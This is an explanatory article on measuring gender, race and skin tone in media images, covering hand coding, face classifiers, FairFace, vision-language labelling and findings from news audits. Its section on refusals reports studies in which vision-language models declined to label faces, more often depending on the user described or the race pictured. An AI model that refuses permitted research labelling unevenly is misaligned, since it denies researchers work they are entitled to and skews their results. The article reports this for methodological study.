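# Measuring gender and race in media images with computer vision, and the ethics of classifying the people pictured

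## What does an audit of media images measure?

A media image audit systematically counts the people who appear in a set of published images or video and records how the images show them. The set might be a year of one newspaper's photographs, a season of television advertising or the picture books on a school reading list. Auditors record a gender for each person, and often a race, skin tone or age, then calculate each group's share of the total. Academics, broadcasters, advertisers and campaign groups run these audits.

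For decades, people audited media images by looking at them and filling in forms. Software now does much of this work, usually in two stages. A face detector locates the faces in an image without identifying the people. A face attribute classifier then assigns each face to a category such as female, Black or aged 30 to 39.

Researchers usually count who appears in media images because they believe pictures affect the people who see them. An and Kwak (2019), in *Gender and Racial Diversity in Commercial Brands' Advertising Images on Social Media*, draw on two theories from communication research. Social learning theory holds that people pick up attitudes and behaviour by watching others, without first-hand experience. Cultivation theory holds that images seen repeatedly shape what viewers believe about the world. Another reason for counting is fairness in public life. Jia, Lansdall-Welfare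 and colleagues (2016), in *Women Are Seen More than Heard in Online Newspapers*, use the sociologist Gaye Tuchman's phrase "symbolic annihilation" for the way news sidelines women, and cite feminist researchers who think this damages democracy. A count of faces can establish who was in the pictures, but it tests none of these claims, and showing how the pictures affected anyone requires evidence about viewers.

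### Counting by hand

Social scientists call the manual method content analysis. Researchers draw a sample of material, write a codebook (the rules for what counts as a case and which categories apply) and train people, known as coders, to use it.

The best-known example is the Global Media Monitoring Project. Its *GMMP 2025 Key Findings* (2025) recounts that feminist activists, scholars and communicators met in Bangkok in 1994 and decided to monitor the world's news on a single day the following year. Volunteers have repeated the exercise about every five years since.

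The percentages in a media audit depend on many coding decisions. Under the Global Media Monitoring Project's *Methodology Guide* (2025), newspaper coders take 12 to 14 stories from the main news pages and skip editorials, cartoons and advertising. They count a person if the story is about them, quotes them or draws on an interview with them. They exclude groups and people whom the story merely mentions. For each person, they record sex (female, male, gender diverse or "do not know"), occupation and function in the story, such as expert, spokesperson or eyewitness. They also record whether the story presents the person as a victim or survivor, and whether a photograph of them appears. Some of these entries are clerical, but others require judgment. For example, coders count a person as a victim even if the story never uses the word, provided the language or images evoke something like pity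 or horror.

Two coders can read such a rule differently, so careful projects have more than one person code the same material. MEDCON, a project that coded the actors and arguments in news items, had two people code everything and settle their differences by discussion, and it rotated the pairs so that no pair's habits would affect all the data, according to its *Coding Procedure*. Discussion improves the data but doesn't show how often the coders initially differed, so researchers also calculate an agreement rate. The raw rate overstates reliability because coders can agree by chance. If three quarters of the people in a sample are men, two coders who guessed at random in those proportions would still agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. In this example, raw agreement of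 90% becomes a kappa of (0.90 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625), or about 0.73.

The latest monitoring day was 6 May 2025. *Who Makes the News* (Macharia, Dueñas Guzmán and Molina, 2025) covers 30,049 stories and 58,563 people from 94 countries (its methodological annex gives 92). Women made up 26% of the people in print, radio and television news, up from 17% in 1995. The share rose seven points by 2010 and only two points since. Women were 29% of the people on news websites and 23% of the experts in print and broadcast news. North American print and broadcast news came closest to parity at 40%, while Asia and the Middle East were both at 19%.

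At that scale, having several people code the same story was not feasible, so the error rate is unknown. The project relied instead on training, on coders working in pairs where possible, and on automatic checks for odd entries. That is probably good enough for recording the sex of a prime minister, but less so for judging whether a story "clearly challenges" a stereotype. The list of countries also changes between editions; 116 took part in 2020. Macharia and colleagues weight each country's data by population, number of outlets and audience reach, and argue that this keeps the editions comparable. But weighting cannot make up for a country that sent no data, and the one-point rise since 2020 should be given little importance. The rise since 1995 is harder to attribute to a changing sample, because it appears in every region.

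On race the project has much less to offer. A single yes-or-no question covers sexual, ethnic, racial, religious and other minorities together.

### Perceived and self-identified attributes

A coder cannot know from a photograph alone how the person in it would describe themselves. The Global Media Monitoring Project's *England, Northern Ireland, Scotland and Wales National Report* (2025) calls judging gender and race from presentation "an imperfect and subjective exercise". Its coders entered "unsure" when they could not decide. The report adds that its data therefore contain no non-binary people, a result of the method that is not evidence about who was in the news.

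Perceived gender or race is the category that an observer, human or machine, assigns from appearance, while self-identified gender or race is the category a person gives for themselves. The two can differ. A coder may see cropped hair and a suit and enter "male" for someone who identifies as a woman, and a coder or classifier may label a man white when he describes himself as Black. An audit that works from pictures alone records only perceived categories, and researchers dispute whether these can stand in for self-identified ones.

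### What software added and what it dropped

Computer vision lets an audit cover more images than any volunteer network could label by hand in a reasonable time. Jia and colleagues collected 2,353,652 articles from more than 950 English-language news outlets between October 2014 and April 2015. They also retrieved 1,376,824 lead images, at most one per article. A face detector found faces in 472,186 of those images, roughly a third, and a classifier then labelled the faces male or female. An and Kwak used Face++, a commercial face analysis service, to analyse 85,957 advertising images from 73 brands.

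Repeated measurement may matter more than the number of images collected, because a one-day sample reflects whatever happened the day before. In the British data for 2025, women made up 42% of the people in internet news, up from 27% five years earlier. The national team notes that news sites heavily featured pictures of female celebrities at the previous evening's Met Gala, a New York fashion event. Some of the increase may be a real change and some may be due to the gala. Software that collects pictures every day for six months can separate the two.

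A face detector counts only visible faces. Nine soldiers standing behind a minister add nine to the count, though a coder following the monitoring project's guide would leave them out as a group. A scientist who is quoted at length but not pictured adds nothing. The count also omits people's roles, since the label "female" is the same for an expert, a victim and a passer-by. Hand coders found that print and broadcast news presented 10% of women and 5% of men as victims, a difference that a tally of faces could not reveal.

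Dignity is even harder to measure. The Global Media Monitoring Project (2025), in its closer readings, sorts articles and images by type, including "blatant" stereotypes, such as women as sex objects, and "subtle" ones. Using this kind of reading, Macharia and colleagues report that newspapers tend to show men in headshots and women in full-body photographs, sometimes in various stages of undress. A gender classifier doesn't record this difference because it labels only the person's gender.

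Audits can recover some of this information. An and Kwak also measured who smiles, and which groups appear in pictures containing both men and women, which they treat as a cue for romance or family life. The second measure is weak, since it would also count a picture of a man and a woman in a work meeting. Researchers can now ask about setting and role using vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. Those answers need checking against human judgement, as gender labels do.

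### Checking the labels

The basic tool for checking is a confusion matrix, a table that sets the software's labels against those given by human coders or by the people themselves. Suppose coders have labelled 1,000 faces and a classifier then labels the same ones:

| | Software: female | Software: male | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders: female | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Coders: male | 35 | 665 | 700 |
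| Total | 305 | 695 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of faces truly in a category that the software puts there. It labelled 270 of the 300 women as female, so recall for women is 90%. Precision is the share of faces the software puts in a category that truly belong there. Of the 305 faces it labelled female, 270 were women, so precision for women is 89%. Which faces "truly" belong in a category depends on who supplied the labels in the matrix's rows. If coders supplied them, the matrix measures how well the software reproduces human perception. To learn how well it matches self-identified gender, an auditor would have to ask the people in the pictures.

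Raising precision often lowers recall. When Jia and colleagues sorted their articles by topic, they set up the software for high precision, which ranged from 73.5% (environment) to 98.3% (sports) on test collections. This reduced coverage, and only 62.7% of the articles received a topic. Some of the rest will have belonged to none of the twelve topics, and the software will have missed others.

### The unit of counting

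Even with perfect labels, an auditor has to decide what to count. Suppose there are three photographs, where the first shows nine men and one woman, the second shows one woman, and the third shows one man.

| What the auditor counts | Calculation | Result for women |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 2 of 12 | 17% |
| Average of each photo's share | (10% + 100% + 0%) ÷ 3 | 37% |
| Photos with at least one woman | 2 of 3 | 67% |

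All three figures are correct. The first is women's share of all the people pictured, the second is their share in a typical picture, and the third is the share of pictures that include a woman. The third is the easiest to misuse. Women and men each appear in two of the three photographs, so by that measure they are equal, even though there are ten men and two women.

Measuring face size gives yet another result. Suppose the three photographs are the same size, and each face in the group shot fills 1% of the frame, the lone woman's face 20% and the lone man's 10%. Women's faces then make up 53% of the total face area (21 of 40 points). The same three pictures could support both an editor's claim that women are prominent in the paper and a critic's claim that they are scarce.

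This choice comes up in real audits, often without much notice. An and Kwak calculate women's share of the faces for each brand and then average across brands, which gives 50.5% on Instagram and 47.1% on Facebook. A brand with sixty usable pictures therefore counts as much as one with thousands. This average suits a question about how brands behave, but not one about what a person scrolling through the pictures would see, because the brands that post the most would supply most of them.

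An audit's result also depends on whether it counts people or pictures of people. Macharia and colleagues found that 31% of the women in newspaper stories were shown in a photograph, compared with 23% of the men. Most of the people photographed were still men, because women were only 26% of the people in those stories. Together, these figures imply that women were roughly 32% of the people photographed. Counting faces would therefore put women's share about six points higher than counting everyone in the same stories, even if neither count contained coding errors.

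The same people appear in the media repeatedly. The text half of the study by Jia and colleagues contains 2,171,239 references to 116,862 different people, about 19 each on average, and a head of government will have had far more. Software that finds faces without recognising whose they are can count only appearances, so one woman in fifty photographs counts the same as fifty women photographed once each.

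For video, the natural unit is screen time, which is how long a person or group is visible. Software usually estimates it by checking frames at a fixed interval, say one a second, and counting the faces in them. In a bulletin where a female presenter was on screen for six minutes and eight men appeared for thirty seconds each, women would make up one in nine of the people shown (11%) but have 60% of the screen time. A reporter who speaks over footage of a flood has no screen time, though the monitoring project's volunteers would have counted her.

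## How does software assign a gender or race to a pictured face?

Suppose a news site publishes a photograph of a finance minister at a podium, with two aides behind her and rows of journalists in the background. To include it in an audit, software has to download the picture, find the faces and convert each one into numbers that it can compare with those of faces people have already labelled. Some pictures and people drop out during this process, so the final percentages describe only those that remain.

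### From web page to face

*Measuring Gender Bias in News Images* (Jia, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini, 2015) describes an earlier system by the same team as the study of online newspapers, and reports how much each step removed. The team collected 885,573 English-language articles from the feeds of 882 outlets between October 2014 and January 2015. Their program looked for the address of each article's image in the web page's header, which readers don't see.

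| What the program found | Articles |
|---|---|
| No image address | 377,269 |
| An address that yielded no image | 47,811 |
| A logo | 133,715 |
| An image without a face | 178,652 |
| An image with a face | 148,126 |

The team got faces from only 17% of the articles, and some outlets lost more articles than others. The *New York Times*, *The Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* almost never put an image address in the header, so the team had to leave them out of its comparison of outlets.

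The program treated an image as a logo if its address appeared on ten or more articles. This is a simple way to remove mastheads, but it would also remove a columnist's portrait that runs beside every article they write. It would miss a news agency's picture of the minister that fifty sites had each saved under a different address. An auditor has to compare the pictures themselves to find those copies. Whether to remove them depends on what the auditor wants to measure, since a photograph printed in fifty papers reached the readers of all fifty.

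Next, a face detector draws a box around each face it finds. The 2015 system used the Viola-Jones method, which moves a window across the picture at several sizes and tests each position for patterns of light and dark typical of a face. Newer detectors are neural networks. Both kinds tend to miss people who are turned away, blurred, partly hidden or far from the camera.

Hong, Crichton and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Who and What Appears in a Decade of US Cable TV*, ran a face detector on one frame every three seconds from 244,038 hours of CNN, Fox and MSNBC, and found 306 million faces. They then counted faces by eye in 250 frames from each year. In those frames, about 98% of the detector's boxes contained a face, but the detector found only about 74% of the faces a person could see. Many of the faces it missed were in crowds, such as the audience at a political rally. In the photograph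 of the minister, a detector would probably find her and one aide, but it could easily miss most of the journalists, and the other aide if he had turned his head.

Many auditors also discard faces below a minimum size, because they contain too little detail for a classifier. Jia and colleagues went further in 2015 and kept only the largest face in each image, so they would have counted only the minister, one woman, in this scene. Hong and colleagues counted every face they detected, so they would have counted one woman and one man.

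### From face to label

Software first converts a cropped face into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the face. A classifier can't use the cropped face directly because two photographs of one woman may have hardly any pixels in common. Hong and colleagues used FaceNet, a neural network that produces 128 numbers per face. Its developers trained it to recognise people by placing pictures of the same person close together and pictures of different people far apart. Women's faces also tend to lie nearer to other women's than to men's, so the embedding is useful for labelling gender.

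The simplest way to use it is a nearest-neighbour classifier. Hong and colleagues labelled 12,669 randomly chosen faces by hand as male or female and stored their embeddings. For each new face, the classifier measures the distance to the stored ones:

distance = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₁₂₈ − b₁₂₈)²]

Here a₁ to a₁₂₈ are the numbers for the new face and b₁ to b₁₂₈ those for a stored one. The classifier then gives the new face the most common label among the few closest stored faces. If four of the five faces nearest to the minister's are labelled "female" and one is labelled "male", the classifier labels her "female". The method copies the judgement that someone made about similar faces, without any theory of what a woman looks like. On 6,000 new faces, it agreed with human coders 97.2% of the time.

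The other common design is a neural network that outputs a probability for each category. During training, the network labels faces whose category the developers have already recorded, and an algorithm adjusts its internal settings to reduce the errors. For a new face, its last layer produces one score per category. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose a network with three race categories scores the aide's face 2.0 for White, 1.0 for Latino and 0.1 for Middle Eastern:

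| | Score | *e* to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.0 | 7.39 | 66% |
| Latino | 1.0 | 2.72 | 24% |
| Middle Eastern | 0.1 | 1.11 | 10% |

The probabilities always sum to 100%, so a network without an "unclear" category will divide the full 100% among the races even when the box contains the back of a head.

An auditor who adds up labels usually keeps only the most probable category for each face. If a hundred faces all had the probabilities in the table, the audit would report a hundred White people. But if those probabilities were accurate, about 34 of the hundred would belong to the other two groups.

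One way to handle uncertain faces is to set a cut-off, say 70%, and drop any face whose top probability falls below it, as the aide's does. The remaining labels are more often right, but classifiers tend to be less certain about some groups than others. Suppose an audit starts with 800 White and 200 Latino faces, and 90% of the White faces and 50% of the Latino faces pass. The audit keeps 720 White and 100 Latino faces, so the Latino share falls from 20% to 12% even if every label is correct.

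Ibrahim, Rahwan and colleagues (2026) had this problem with names instead of faces. In *On-Screen Inertia*, they inferred the race of Hollywood cast and crew from the names in film credits and dropped everyone for whom the software's confidence was 0.5 or lower. They acknowledge that minority names tend to get lower scores, so the rule probably excluded minority people disproportionately. They therefore call their estimates of minority under-representation conservative, which seems backwards because losing minority names would make the gap look larger than it is.

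### Where the labels come from

Gender and race classifiers both reproduce labels that people supplied. For race, the labels very often come from the online workers who labelled FairFace, a collection of 108,501 face images that Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built at the University of California, Los Angeles.

Older collections relied heavily on celebrities and politicians, most of them White. Kärkkäinen and Joo took most of their pictures from a public archive of Flickr photographs and added some from Twitter, newspapers and other websites. They first labelled 7,125 faces drawn at random to estimate the racial make-up of each country's pictures, then adjusted how many images they took from each country. They stopped sampling the United States and Europe once they had enough White faces. They kept faces as small as 50 by 50 pixels.

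Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged the race, gender and age group of each face in the FairFace dataset. If at least two agreed, their answer became the label. If all three differed, Kärkkäinen and Joo sent the image to three more workers, and discarded it if those three also failed to agree. They then trained a model on the labels, ran it over the same images and rechecked by hand any label that differed from the model's prediction. Nobody asked the people in the photographs their race, so the labels record perceived race. The dataset also excludes the faces that workers disagreed about most, so hard-to-classify faces are underrepresented.

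The seven groups are White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Kärkkäinen and Joo began with the categories of the US census and split some of them. They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found too few examples, so a classifier trained on FairFace will put a Native American politician into one of these seven groups. They acknowledged that many people treat Latino as an ethnicity, but counted it as a race on the grounds that observers can judge it from a face.

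FairFace suited auditors because it was free, covered groups that earlier collections had merged or left out, and appeared after most companies had stopped offering a race classifier. It also worked better on news photographs, the kind of picture auditors care about. Kärkkäinen and Joo trained the same type of network on FairFace and on three older collections, then tested each network on 8,000 faces from photographs posted by news organisations. The network trained on LFWA+, a collection drawn from newspaper photographs, labelled only 66% of the women correctly, compared with 96% for the one trained on FairFace. Race was much harder to classify. The FairFace network matched human labels for 95% of White faces but only 27% of Latino faces and 15% of Southeast Asian faces.

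Researchers still use FairFace widely. *Cultural evolution of human beauty standards* (2025), a study of fashion images, takes its gender and race labels from the FairFace model and merges every group except White into a single "non-White" category. Confusing Latino and Southeast Asian faces therefore doesn't affect the count, but labelling a Latino person White still does. Researchers also use FairFace to test newer systems. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests several models on 2,000 FairFace images and finds that all of them do poorly on the Latino and Southeast Asian categories. A low score means that a model often disagrees with the Mechanical Turk workers who labelled the faces, but it doesn't show who was right or whether the face offered enough evidence to tell.

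### Measuring skin tone instead

Some auditors avoid racial categories and instead record how light or dark a person's skin appears. This is useful for studying colourism, the preference for lighter skin that can operate within a racial group as well as between groups. For example, an advertiser might feature many Black models but choose only light-skinned ones, which a count by race would not show.

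Human raters commonly use two scales to classify skin tone. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised the older one to predict how skin reacts to sunlight. Its six types range from skin that always burns and never tans to deeply pigmented skin that hardly ever burns. It was never meant for describing photographs, and it has relatively few types for darker skin. The sociologist Ellis Monk designed a scale for describing appearance, with ten tones numbered from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). A rater picks the tone on a palette that most closely matches the face.

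Software can also calculate a tone from the pixels. It first converts their colours to a system called CIELAB, in which L\* stands for lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white), and b\* for the position between blue and yellow. A standard formula then gives the individual typology angle, which is higher for lighter skin:

angle = arctan[(L\* − 50) ÷ b\*]

The trouble is that a camera records the light reflected from the skin, and that depends on the lamp as well as on the person. Here is one face under three invented lighting conditions:

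| Lighting | L\* | b\* | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even daylight | 70 | 15 | 53° |
| Shade | 60 | 15 | 34° |
| Warm indoor lamp | 70 | 25 | 39° |

This person's skin falls in the usual "light" band in daylight and the "intermediate" band in the other two pictures. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of AI image generators, warns that colour grading and retouching also change pixel values while the person looks the same to a viewer, and that studies using raw pixel colour may mistake lighting for skin tone. Unlike a formula applied to raw pixels, a human rater can make some allowance for a dim room.

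Kärkkäinen and Joo considered using skin colour in place of race but rejected it, partly because lighting affects it and partly because tone has only one dimension. When they measured the skin-tone angle across FairFace, East Asian and White faces overlapped too much for it to separate them. This is a good reason not to use tone as a stand-in for race, but not a reason to avoid measuring tone for its own sake. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) measured both race and skin tone in AI-generated pictures. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo departed furthest overall from census figures on race but produced the widest range of skin tones. Reporting only one of these results would have misled readers about the other.

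### Asking a model a question

An auditor using a vision-language model can write a question instead of training a classifier. The model receives a picture, a question such as "What is the gender of the person in the image?" and a list of lettered options. It outputs a letter, which a program converts into a label. The auditor can add a category by editing the question.

This flexibility means that wording and framing now affect the result. Some models tend to pick whichever option comes first, so careful auditors shuffle the options. *Bias in the Picture* (2025) asked a range of models open-ended questions about 1,343 news images and found that the visual context shifted their answers, with the greatest risk of bias for gender and occupation. Background seems to matter less when the question is narrowly about gender. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* compares tightly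 cropped faces with looser crops that include some background. In conventional models, which write their answers one word after another, gender accuracy differed by less than four percentage points between the two crops.

### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

The largest published example combines the two approaches by training a conventional classifier on labels produced by vision-language models. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) set out to label everyone in 400 million captioned web images that developers have used to train other AI models. Some links had gone dead, so the team worked with the 375.7 million images it could still download.

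The researchers began with a detector that finds whole people, so that someone facing away from the camera would still be counted. They kept any box with a confidence of at least 0.25, a low threshold that catches more people but also lets in some false detections. The detector produced 276.8 million boxes (an appendix gives 267.4 million). One person then checked 200 images and judged 82.5% of them correct. Another 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and in 7.5% the detector had missed someone.

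The team chose a minimum size by gradually shrinking 1,286 pictures of people whose perceived gender human annotators had already labeled. Once the shorter side fell below 30 pixels, the models they tested no longer reached 90% agreement with the human labels. Removing every box below that size left 199.9 million people in 107.5 million images.

For gender, the team prompted three vision-language models, InternVL3, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.6, to classify 3 million of the boxes as male, female, both or unclear, and to choose "unclear" unless they were sure. All three gave the same answer for about 73% of the boxes. The team selected 25,000 examples of each category from these, accepting agreement between two models for some of the rare "both" cases. They used 80% of the examples to train a smaller classifier that could process the entire collection, and kept the rest for tuning and testing.

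For race, Girrbach and colleagues added a step. They searched the captions for country names and racial or ethnic terms, and sampled a million boxes for each of seven categories close to FairFace's. They kept a box only if all three models chose the category that the caption suggested, which left 33.5% of the boxes for "Black" but only 2.7% for "Latino". If a caption mentioned Brazil and one model labelled the woman pictured White, they discarded her box. The classifier therefore learned "Latino" from people who fit a strong visual stereotype. The team more or less concedes this when it describes its labels as recording visual cues that people associate with a group.

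On examples held back from training, the classifier scored 97.2% for gender and 87.3% for race. These scores overstate its accuracy, because three models had already agreed on nearly all the examples. In a tougher test, on two other collections that people had labeled by hand, the gender classifier matched 95% and 90% of the labels, though Girrbach and colleagues suspect that about a tenth of the labels in the second collection are wrong.

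Two people also labelled 648 of the LAION images. They and the classifier never disagreed over whether someone was male or female, only over whether the picture was clear enough to tell. The classifier sometimes assigned a gender from clothing when most of the person was out of sight. On race, the average kappa was 0.64 between the classifier and a human, and 0.65 between the two humans. The software therefore agreed with a person about as well as the two people agreed with each other, which is a success if the aim is to imitate an observer. Better software could hardly score higher, because the two people disagreed so often, particularly over White, Latino and Middle Eastern faces.

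In the full collection, the classifier labelled 42% of the boxes male and 35% female. Excluding the unclear and mixed boxes, about 45% were labelled female. For race, it labelled more than half of the boxes "unclear" and 28% White, about four times the share of the next largest group, Black. An audit could truthfully report that boxes labelled White make up 28% of all boxes or at least 56% of those with a racial label. When the team tried a stricter cut-off for race, the White share rose further, as in the invented example of 800 White and 200 Latino faces.

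Girrbach and colleagues then searched the captions for 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of the matching images with its share of the whole collection. The share of men was 57% higher among the matching images, that of Black people 51% higher, and that of Middle Eastern people 206% higher, or about three times their share of the whole collection. White and East Asian shares were each 22% lower. Some of the Middle Eastern figure could come from classifier error, since the classifier's input includes clothing as well as faces, and a uniform or headscarf might affect the label it assigns. An increase that large is unlikely to be all error, but I would want the comparison repeated with human labels before relying on the exact number.

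They also tested whether models trained on such images learn the same associations. For each of more than two thousand words for occupations and social roles, they measured how often pictures captioned with the word showed women, and how strongly a trained model linked the word with women. In a linear fit, the first measure explained roughly 60 to 70% of the variation in the second, both for CLIP, which matches pictures with text, and for the image generator Stable Diffusion.

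### Media images and refusals

Researchers have also begun to use vision-language models on media images. Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4 with Vision describe the gender, posture and portrayal of every person shown on 11,951 film posters from the 1950s to the 2020s. A program then searched the descriptions for words such as "commanding" or "seductive" to sort the portrayals into types. When compared with human coding, the gender labels were 99.5% accurate and the portrayal types 88.1%. Gender is easy to label on posters because designers make the stars large and recognisable, so accuracy may be lower for crowded news photographs.

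In political communication research, *Seeing Candidates at Scale* (2026) compares GPT-4o with two face-analysis tools at identifying politicians and counting people in Instagram posts and stories. With video, researchers must also choose what to give the model, such as a few still frames or a transcript. *What Does the Model See?* (2026) notes that the results depend on this choice and that studies rarely compare the alternatives.

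Vision-language models sometimes refuse to label a face, a failure that older classifiers do not have. In *Refusal as Silence*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4V to label people in the same set of pictures as male or female, changing only how the prompt described the user making the request. Refusals were significantly more common when the prompt described a transgender or non-binary user. In the earlier version of the study, *Refusal as Silence* (2024), the model declined to label about 40% of 630 images when the prompt described a Black transgender user, and about 25% when it described a Hispanic non-binary user.

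Refusals are worse for an audit if they depend on who is in the picture. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *VISTA*, asked six models identical questions about pictures of people from five racial and ethnic groups, and found refusal rates from 0 to 65%. Phi-3.5-Vision declined 64.7% of the questions about Asian people, which the other models answered normally. Most of the pictures were AI-generated, but the gap persisted with a small set of FairFace photographs. The questions were general and not necessarily requests for a racial label, so the rates may differ in an actual audit. The models in both studies date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

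Refusals can distort the measured shares in the same way as a cut-off. If a model refuses to label 65 of 100 Asian people and none of 100 White people, the Asian share of the labelled faces is 26% instead of 50%. An auditor can prevent this by recording refusals as a separate category and passing those pictures to human coders.

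## What have audits of news images found?

The best-known audits of news images used purpose-built classifiers or commercial face-analysis services, not vision-language models, so refusals to classify people did not distort their figures. All found more men than women. Only two classified race, and both examined the *New York Times* and Fox News.

### How often women appear

In the articles that Jia and colleagues collected between October 2014 and April 2015, 69.6% of the faces were male, as were 77.0% of the people named in the text. Women's share was higher in pictures than in text at more than 96% of the outlets and in every topic except politics. The face classifier had scored 96.4% on a standard test collection. When the team checked 1,000 names by hand, the software had the right gender for 97.1% of those that belonged to people.

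Jia and colleagues relate this gap to a tradition in Western philosophy that links women with the body and men with the mind. Their counts fit that idea but don't test it. The faces and names also came from partly different articles, because the software could identify people by name in 1,065,770 articles, more than twice as many as had a picture with a face. Still, Ash, Durante and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Representation and Stereotypes in News Media*, found a similar gap when they compared faces with gendered words, such as "her" and "king", instead of names. Between 2000 and 2020, women averaged 29% of the faces with *New York Times* articles and 28% with Fox News articles, but only 24% and 23% of the gendered words in the text were female.

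*Men Appear Twice as Often as Women in News Photos on Facebook* (Lam, Wojcik and colleagues, 2019), a Pew Research Center study, examined Facebook posts by 17 national US outlets from April to June 2018. Software found faces in 22,342 of the 44,056 photographs. Women were 33% of the 53,067 people in these photographs, and their share ranged from 25% to 46% across outlets. Of these photographs, 53% showed only men, 22% showed only women and 25% showed both. The average share of women per photograph was also 33%, so the result was not due to a few photographs of crowds of men.

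The Pew team built a classifier by retraining an image-recognition network on 26,981 faces. It was right for 95% of the faces held back from training, but matched human coders on only 87% of faces from the Facebook posts. The second test also left out faces on which the coders disagreed. The classifier's estimate that men made up 67% of faces in the whole collection is probably still about right, because the coders labelled 63% of a random sample of 998 faces as men.

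Hong and colleagues removed the commercials from their 244,038 hours of CNN, Fox and MSNBC, which left 175,858 hours of news broadcast between 1 January 2010 and 23 July 2019. Female-presenting faces, their term for faces that observers would perceive as female, were on screen 28.7% of the time, and male-presenting faces 60.2%. These shares overlap when a woman and a man appear together. Women were 28.9% of the individual faces, or 30.4% after correcting for the classifier's errors.

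This is the best evidence on change, because it applies one method to the same channels for almost ten years. In 2010 women had 0.41 hours on screen for every hour men had, and by 2019 they had 0.54. But a few people can change these figures. Female and male presenters had equal screen time on CNN between May and August 2015. After that, male presenters rose from 14% to 24% of airtime and female presenters from 13% to 16%, largely because three hosts, Anderson Cooper, Chris Cuomo and Don Lemon, appeared far more. Across the three channels, 1,260 people accounted for 47% of faces in the news.

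### Which subjects show women

Jia and colleagues found that women were 41% of the faces in entertainment news, 20% in politics and 64% in fashion, the only topic where they outnumbered men. Three years later, Lam and colleagues found 40% for entertainment, 33% for immigration, 26% for sport and 22% for the economy. Ash and colleagues found women under-represented in every section except lifestyle, with the lowest shares in sport, cars and world news.

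The figures for sport vary more. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Racial and Gender Bias* (Ibrahim, Zaffar and colleagues, 2024) covers images from the *New York Times* and Fox News between 2012 and 2022. Men accounted for 81.5% of sports images in the *Times* and 89% at Fox, so women's share was well below Pew's 26%. One reason may be that Pew counted any post that mentioned sport, not just those in a sports section. Another is the lower accuracy of Pew's classifier. If only 10% of the people in a set of photographs are women, and a classifier mislabels 13% of each gender, it will report about 20% women, because it mislabels more men as women than women as men.

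An outlet might show few women because it covers topics in which most of the people are men. To check, Jia and colleagues calculated the share of men they would expect from each outlet's mix of topics. Men were 79.9% of the faces in politics and 59.3% in entertainment, so an outlet that divided its coverage equally between the two would be expected to show 69.6% men. The topic mix accounted for the scarcity of women in *Forbes* magazine's pictures but not in its text, where men's share of the people named was about five percentage points higher than expected. At the Australian site News.com.au, women's share was three to four points higher than expected. The calculation takes the gender balance within each topic as given, so it would not reveal a bias shared by all outlets, such as editors choosing men for politics stories when they could have chosen women.

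Hong and colleagues used captions to identify which words were spoken while women and men were on screen. The words most associated with women concerned health, family and women's job titles, such as "pregnant", "husband" and "congresswoman". Those most associated with men concerned foreign affairs, conflict and public spending. Weather and business terms were associated almost equally with both, which the researchers attribute to a few prominent female forecasters and correspondents. The person on screen is not always the one speaking, so these associations do not show what women and men talk about.

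### Smiles, age and prominence

*Revealing the Hidden Patterns of News Photos* (Kwak and An, 2016) used more than two million news photographs from January 2016, but its results on gender come from about 19,000 records at seven outlets (the BBC, Bloomberg, CNN, Fox News, the Huffington Post, Reuters and *Time*). Google's image software found joy on 24% of the 11,127 faces, but sorrow on only 62 faces and anger on 13, even though much of the news is bad. Microsoft's face software estimated each person's gender, age and strength of smile. In its estimates, women smiled more than men and looked younger at all seven outlets, although the difference in smiling was very small at Reuters.

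Women may smile more in news pictures because editors prefer pictures of smiling women, or because the women smiled more when the pictures were taken. Kwak and An cite an analysis of 162 research reports that found women generally smile more than men. Subject matter could also contribute, since people pictured in articles with a happier tone smiled more, and women outnumbered men in CNN's health and lifestyle sections. Kwak and An compared women and men within each outlet but not within each section. To separate these explanations, researchers would need the pictures that editors rejected as well as the ones they published.

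The ages are also guesses from appearance, which make-up and retouching can affect. Hong and colleagues had firmer evidence because they looked up the presenters' dates of birth. Weighted by screen time, women presenting cable news were on average 6.3 years younger than the men, though the gap had narrowed in recent years. They also recorded the hair colour of 145 female presenters by hand. Blonde women had 64.7% of female presenters' screen time on Fox, 56.6% on CNN and 36.6% on MSNBC. The researchers compare these shares with the roughly 11% of Americans who are naturally blonde, but this comparison exaggerates the contrast because many women dye their hair.

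Lam and colleagues measured prominence by face size. The average man's face filled 3.8% of the photograph and the average woman's 3.5%. Women's faces were 19% smaller than men's in posts about the economy but 7% larger in posts about entertainment. Hand coders for the Global Media Monitoring Project reported that newspapers tend to print headshots of men and full-length pictures of women, which would make women's faces smaller. At six of the 17 outlets, however, women's faces were larger on average.

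### Race in the *New York Times* and on Fox News

Ash and colleagues collected 2,219,267 online articles published between 2000 and 2020, 1,284,939 from the *New York Times* and 934,328 from Fox. They excluded opinion columns, obituaries and weather reports. About 690,000 articles had an image, and roughly two thirds of those images contained a face. The team converted each face into an embedding and trained a classifier on FairFace, which Mechanical Turk workers had labelled. On FairFace images held back from training, its gender predictions were correct 91% of the time and its race predictions 73% of the time.

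The table gives each group's average share of the faces in an article's image. The racial shares do not add up to 100% because the classifier had other categories, such as Middle Eastern.

| | *New York Times* | Fox News |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 29% | 28% |
| White | 62% | 64% |
| Black | 12% | 13% |
| Hispanic | 7% | 9% |
| Asian | 7% | 5% |

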